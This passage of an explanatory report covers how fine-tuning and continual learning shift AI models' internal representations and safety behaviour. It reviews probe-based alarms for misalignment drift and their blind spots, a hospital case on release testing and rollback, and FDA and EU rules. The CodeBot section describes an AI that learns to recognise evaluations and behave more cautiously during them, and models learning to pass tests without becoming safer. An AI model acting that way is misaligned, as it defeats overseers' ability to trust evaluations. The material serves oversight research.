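| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for malice | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the average movement | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The pattern across traits matters because harmless training also moves representations. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers moved Llama's representations 72% as much as the dangerous ones did, but the alarm method still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints across all four models.

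### Do old probes and features still work?

Using the same probe on every checkpoint assumes that it keeps measuring the same thing. In the study by Duan described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning often broke old classifiers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found much less damage to probes that detect harmful requests. Probes trained on four base models were applied unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on one set of prompts and 0.053 on another. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from what the probes detect, since Duan's classifiers for refusals were also fairly robust.

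AUROC stayed stable, but the original probes produced many false positives at their default threshold. They wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% on the successors trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

How well a probe works after further training also depends on its design and its position in the text. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's performance from its internal state. One type trained on an early checkpoint kept an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final one, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred well when applied to the text itself. At the last position before the answer, however, even probes fitted to each version did worse after further training in four of six model families,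 a decline that monitoring only the text positions would have missed.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many often interpretable features, also have a mixed record after fine-tuning. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. For a small Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues reported in 2026 that features from base models usually stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a persona-vector map of many traits still holds after fine-tuning.

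*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps its autoencoders frozen so that any change in the features must come from the model. But a feature can change either because the model now uses it differently or because the autoencoder no longer fits the model's activations. Checking how well the autoencoder reconstructs the new activations can help distinguish these cases.

According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), when the original labelled texts are available, refitting a probe on the new model takes little compute and is usually better than transferring the old one. An operator who refits should still keep the old probe's results, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the readings came from the model or the new probe.

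### Setting alarms from harmless updates

The hospital could raise an alarm whenever an update moves a group of reference images further than any past harmless update did. If it has records of 12 harmless updates and the next update is of the same kind, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 13, or about 8%. Checking several groups and layers raises that chance. The records should cover a whole year, because updates at a change of season may move the images further than other updates do.

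To get more examples, the hospital could repeat a harmless update with different random seeds. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two language models on medical advice and applied Nghiem and colleagues' trait measurements. Changing only the training seed shifted the readings by up to about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while resampling the test prompts shifted them by only 1% to 3%. A hospital that estimated the noise by resampling its reference images would therefore set its alarm threshold far too low.

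The baseline also has to be a model that has had a harmless update, not the model before any update. In one of Kaplan's models, training on correct advice did not make the model's behaviour less aligned, but it shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, the hospital needs labels to know that past updates were harmless for rare cases, and those labels are scarce and arrive late. If an earlier update harmed the model's handling of the rare disease and nobody noticed, the alarm will treat similar damage as normal. Second, a record of harmless updates can show only that a new update is unusual, not that it is harmful. Nghiem and colleagues trained their alarm on examples of both safe and dangerous checkpoints, but it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in one test that removed an important source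 of dangerous examples.

An alarm may also need recalibration when the training method changes. The version that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated on LoRA training missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when they updated all the weights instead. It also failed when a model was already misaligned before training began, and recalibrating it didn't fully solve the problem. This is worrying for continual learning, where every later update builds on a failure that goes unnoticed.

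### Do internal alarms come before failures?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests that internal monitoring could detect a decaying safety mechanism while the model still passes most behavioural tests. It also says that mature tools for tracking such mechanisms as the model learns do not yet exist.

In the most direct test, Nghiem and colleagues' alarm gave little advance warning. Across 24 training runs that became dangerous, it went off before the model's behaviour crossed the threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The alarm was still useful because it took fewer resources than testing the model's behaviour at every checkpoint.

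Kaplan's results look more encouraging at first. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B changed as the share of harmful medical advice in its training data rose. The internal reading is a percentage of the full shift, and the last two columns give the fall in aligned answers to questions about self-interest. Both are measured relative to training on correct advice alone.

| Harmful share | Internal power-seeking reading | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on |
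|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 71% | 30 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 94% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

Kaplan took the internal readings with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the model's behaviour in that setting changed at about the same rate as the readings. When 25% of the advice was harmful, the internal reading was barely above the 16% difference between two seeds, and the fall in aligned answers was too small to detect reliably. Testing the model's answers with reasoning off would therefore have revealed the problem about as early as the internal readings did. With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful, by which point the internal reading had already moved most of the way. Each row of the table is a separately trained model, so the table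 shows how sensitive the measurements are but not how much warning they would give during training.

Other internal signals were less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that changes in the added LoRA weights and in gradient size did not consistently coincide with the start of misaligned behaviour. The study measured weights and gradients rather than trait directions, so its results don't directly contradict those of Nghiem and colleagues.

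Some internal measures are likely to change only after the model has failed. In experiments by Davari and colleagues and by Trivedi and Melwani, accuracy collapsed while refitted probes still did fairly well. The language models that Luo and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar also stopped producing the deleted rules long before their representations of those rules degraded. An alarm based on refitted probes could therefore miss a serious failure. The amount of drift is also an unreliable measure of how much information remains. Across Trivedi and Melwani's measurements, its correlation with the refitted probe's performance was only about −0.24.

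Early warning is most plausible when drift slowly reduces the model's margin on a rare case, because the hospital could see the decline months before the answer changes. A single large update would give no such warning. In either case, the model's scores on the reference images already show the change in margin, so an alarm based on hidden layers is useful only if it detects something those scores miss. Badea and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal and found that the better one depended on how they measured harm. Wu found that drift on a task's own inputs closely tracked forgetting, but he measured both at the same checkpoints and so could not show which came first.

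None of these studies followed a deployed model through years of updates or tested whether an internal alarm could predict failures on rare cases. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Cursor updated its coding models with reinforcement learning. The hospital could collect some of the missing evidence by saving the representations and scores of its reference images at every checkpoint. Once the labels for new patients arrive, it could measure how many months before or after the fall in accuracy each alarm went off, and how often the alarms were false.

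## Checking, limiting and reversing updates

An operator has the best chance of preventing harm before an update is used on patients. Suppose the hospital has just trained a candidate checkpoint on August's cases. It tests the candidate, the current checkpoint and the one it originally approved on a set of images kept out of training, including 400 of the rare disease and 300 of the winter infection.

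### Small losses that add up

| | Originally approved | Current | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease caught | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Winter infection caught | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| Common cases correctly left unflagged | 94% | 95% | 95.5% |
| Overall error with August's case mix | 6.04% | 5.15% | 4.67% |

The candidate has the lowest overall error of the three. It also satisfies a rule that lets each update lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity to the rare disease, but its sensitivity is 11 points below the approved checkpoint's.

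Ten earlier updates caused most of that loss. Each one lowered sensitivity by one point and passed the same rule, but together they lowered it from 90% to 80% and raised the number of missed patients from 10 to 20 a month. If the hospital had also limited the total loss since approval to three points, it would have rejected the fourth of those updates. Afdideh and colleagues' sepsis system has a limit of this kind, measured from the original model.

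Chance is also less likely to hide a loss in the comparison with the approved checkpoint. Suppose the candidate misses 24 rare-disease images that the current checkpoint catches, and catches 20 that the current one misses. The loss is one point, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. Against the approved checkpoint, suppose the candidate newly misses 68 images and newly catches 24. The loss is then 11 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Every monthly test can therefore miss a slow decline that is clear from the comparison with the approved checkpoint.

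The hospital could also set a minimum, such as catching at least 85% of rare cases, but on its own this would let a model that started at 95% lose ten points. Under the limit on total loss, if one update raised sensitivity to 94%, later ones could still bring it down to 87%. Measuring the loss from the best checkpoint so far would prevent this, but the best of many test scores is partly luck, so the limit would be too strict. When specialists change their diagnostic criteria, the hospital has to relabel the test images and run the approved checkpoint on them again.

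The candidate also scores five points lower on the winter infection. Patients are unlikely to have it before December, but later updates will start from this candidate, and December's labelled cases will arrive too late to correct the drop for much of the season. The hospital should reject the candidate based on the winter infection test alone, and it needs to include winter images in every release test, even in August.

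Passing such a test is weak evidence of safety when the slice is small. Even if an update does no harm to rare cases and the two checkpoints disagree only as often as in the example, the hospital would need about 1,700 images of the disease, or every case for 17 months, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss. If the hospital also tests several candidates on the same images and releases the one that scores best, the winner's score will be too high on average. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

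### Cases newly answered wrongly

A change in sensitivity is the net effect of new misses and new catches. The candidate's one-point loss came from 24 new misses and 20 new catches, but 4 new misses and no new catches would have given the same result. The hospital should count the newly missed cases separately and ask a specialist to look at them. If the cases have nothing in common, many may have been close to the threshold. If 18 of the 24 show the same subtle form of the disease, the update has probably reduced sensitivity on a slice that nobody had named.

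Published studies show that updated models change many answers, but they seldom report how many correct answers became wrong. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have corrected errors or replaced one wrong answer with another, and a language model can also vary its answers without any update. Guan and colleagues also cite a broader study in which GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's performance shifted on tasks such as mathematics and writing code, and GPT-4 became worse at following instructions.

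Su and Zhang counted forgotten facts directly, and in their smallest model the count varied widely when only the random seed changed. One safe update therefore does little to guarantee that a similar one will be safe. However, they made these counts in a laboratory, not on rare cases in a deployed model.

A limit on new errors can be too strict. Almost any update that changes many answers will make some correct ones wrong, so a ban on new misses would also block updates that catch far more previously missed patients than they newly miss.

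### What the safeguards cost

After rejecting the candidate, the hospital has to decide how to train a replacement. Guan and colleagues warn that updates can make medical models forget rare conditions and patient subgroups. They suggest replaying earlier training data, penalizing changes to the model, or freezing its critical parts. The hospital could also use separate models for different seasons.

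| Safeguard | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slice-balanced replay | Storing labelled images, longer training, correcting the probabilities afterwards | Losses in unnamed groups or those with few stored examples |
| Restricting which weights change | Weaker learning of new cases | Forgetting through the weights that still train |
| Separate seasonal models | Several models to update and test | Poor results for out-of-season patients |
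| Freezing all weights | No adaptation | Growing errors as patients, scanners or criteria change |

Suppose the hospital trains a second candidate from the current checkpoint, drawing half of each batch from stored images balanced across slices. Training takes twice as many steps if it uses as many new images as before. This candidate passes both limits, catching 88% of rare disease cases and 87% of winter infection cases, and correctly leaving 94.8% of common cases unflagged.

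The second candidate's overall error is 5.27%, slightly worse than the current checkpoint's 5.15%. A release rule based on overall error would have accepted the first candidate and rejected the second. In a typical month, the second candidate would catch eight more patients with the rare disease than the current checkpoint, but would also raise about 20 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed case does five times as much harm as a false alarm.

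Restricting which weights change does not require storing patient images. However, it weakened new learning both with Wu's memory table and with Si and Qin's penalty on weight changes, and Wu's model still forgot earlier tasks.

If the hospital used a separate model for each season, it would have to test four sets of weights against every slice, and each model would learn from only about three months of new data a year.

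Freezing a model is the easiest safeguard to check because the model in use is the one that passed the test. But a frozen model performs worse as conditions change, as happened with Kopanitsa's clinical models and Canale's fixed malware detector.

Balanced replay looks like the best first choice for slices that the hospital can name and has enough examples of. Replay did best in Si and Qin's comparison, although none of their classes was rare. When the hospital has too few examples to test an update properly, keeping the current weights may be safer, provided nothing important has changed.

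### Silent trial, partial release and rollback

The second candidate has passed its tests on stored images but has not yet run on live ones. In a silent trial, the hospital runs it on every incoming image for a month without showing its results to doctors, while the current checkpoint keeps making the decisions. This can reveal practical faults, such as a file format the new version cannot read. It also shows how many alerts to expect, which should be about 603 a month instead of 575.

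The trial has the selective labels problem, because patients whom only the candidate flags may never get a confirmatory scan. Specialists can reduce the problem by reading every image on which the two checkpoints disagree, but they will still not see the cases that both miss. A trial in September also contains no winter infections. If the second candidate is as good as its test results suggest, however, a month's delay means about eight more missed patients.

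The hospital could next use the new checkpoint for a random 10% of images. Random assignment gives both versions a similar case mix. If the hospital started with one scanner instead, it could not separate the effect of the update from differences between scanners. At 1,000 images a month, a fault that doubled the number of alerts would show up within days, but worse performance on the rare disease would not show up that quickly because the new checkpoint would process images from only about ten such patients.

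Rollback returns an earlier checkpoint to service. To do this, the hospital has to keep the old weights, the matching alert threshold, the code that prepares the images, and any index or monitor fitted to the old representations. It should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, so that staff don't have to decide during an incident.

The right checkpoint to restore isn't always obvious. The previous one missed 20% of rare cases, while the originally approved one missed 10% but may never have trained on images from a new scanner. The hospital should test both on recent images before it needs to restore one.

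Restoring old weights does not undo decisions already made about patients. The hospital can run the affected month's images through the restored checkpoint and call back patients whose results change. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun stored patient data after an update and whether they will tell patients about clinically meaningful differences. The hospital also has to review that month's records before training on them, because they may list as healthy some patients whose disease the faulty checkpoint missed.

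### When an evaluation expires

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that safety evaluations go out of date when a deployed model keeps learning. Suppose a government safety institute tests a model M and publishes a report. If M keeps learning from its users, it soon becomes M′ and then M″, and the report describes a model that no one uses any more.

The Initiative's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, CodeBot learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason, so CodeBot refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. None of this requires an attacker, because learning to write better code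 updates the same weights that make CodeBot refuse, so ordinary learning can overwrite its safety training.

The Initiative suggests four responses. Drift bounds would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and the model would be re-evaluated automatically if it moved too far. Update logs would record what the model learned from deployment so that investigators could trace how its behaviour changed. Developers could separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring.

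How well a drift bound works depends on how the regulator defines distance. A limit on how far the weights or representations move would block some harmless updates and permit some harmful ones, because a small movement in the wrong direction can change the answer on a rare case. A limit on lost performance in each slice tracks harm more closely, but it protects only the slices on the list. Under the hospital's three-point limit, the original evaluation would stay valid for three months if the model lost one point a month.

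A log would help the hospital find out when the model began to miss the rare disease. Finding the cause could still be hard, because ten updates each contributed a tenth of the loss.

The Initiative concedes that none of its proposals is fully developed and that no mature theory exists for setting drift bounds. If the model learns from constant evaluation, it may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. A model that changes continuously also has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. When it causes harm, investigators may struggle to tell whether the original training or later learning was responsible.

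The Initiative also expected continual learning at scale to be some way off for frontier models. Two months later, Cursor described updating its coding model as often as every five hours. Unlike CodeBot, Cursor's model changes in discrete steps, and the company tests each checkpoint before release, so the tests apply to the version people use. But a new checkpoint every five hours is about 1,750 a year, far more than an outside evaluator could examine closely.

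### Change plans for American medical devices

The FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally need a new submission unless the FDA has agreed to them in advance in a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022.

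The December 2024 text of the FDA's guidance describes three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software will apply them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

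The FDA will consider plans for models that update automatically and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what those updates can change. It recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified version. If a version fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns of instability in intensive care patients. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. Because each version is compared with the original, small losses over successive updates can't add up to much more than the margin without being noticed.

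Plans are much less flexible when the correct answers change. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) that differs from the one in its plan, so it needs a new submission. If a company sold the hospital's model under such a plan, a change in diagnostic criteria could also require a new submission.

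The guidance gives example questions for manufacturers to consider, including which high-risk subgroups need testing, how they will identify changes in performance for those subgroups, and whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. The guidance is nonbinding and does not make slice-level monitoring a general requirement. However, the FDA can require performance standards in an individual plan, and a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action. A subgroup test therefore becomes an obligation for a device if it is written into that device's authorised plan.

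The FDA lists an August 2025 version of this guidance as final. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. Finishing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA (2026) is also seeking views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they reach the market.

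### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also allows for planned changes. A provider of a high-risk system must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition of a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore describe monthly retraining in the initial assessment, much as an American manufacturer does in a change plan.

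The EU AI Act relies on post-market monitoring, which requires providers to collect and review experience from a system's use to identify any need for corrective action. The Act describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 15, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

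The definition of post-market monitoring does not mention subgroups. The 2024 text requires instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups of people. This information could reveal poor performance for a subgroup at release, but the text does not require tracking every subgroup after each update.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, reports that the law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where some of the Act's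 duties can be limited because existing product laws already give enough protection.

Modulos adds that high-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. It is unclear when a model that changes a little every month would count as significantly changed.
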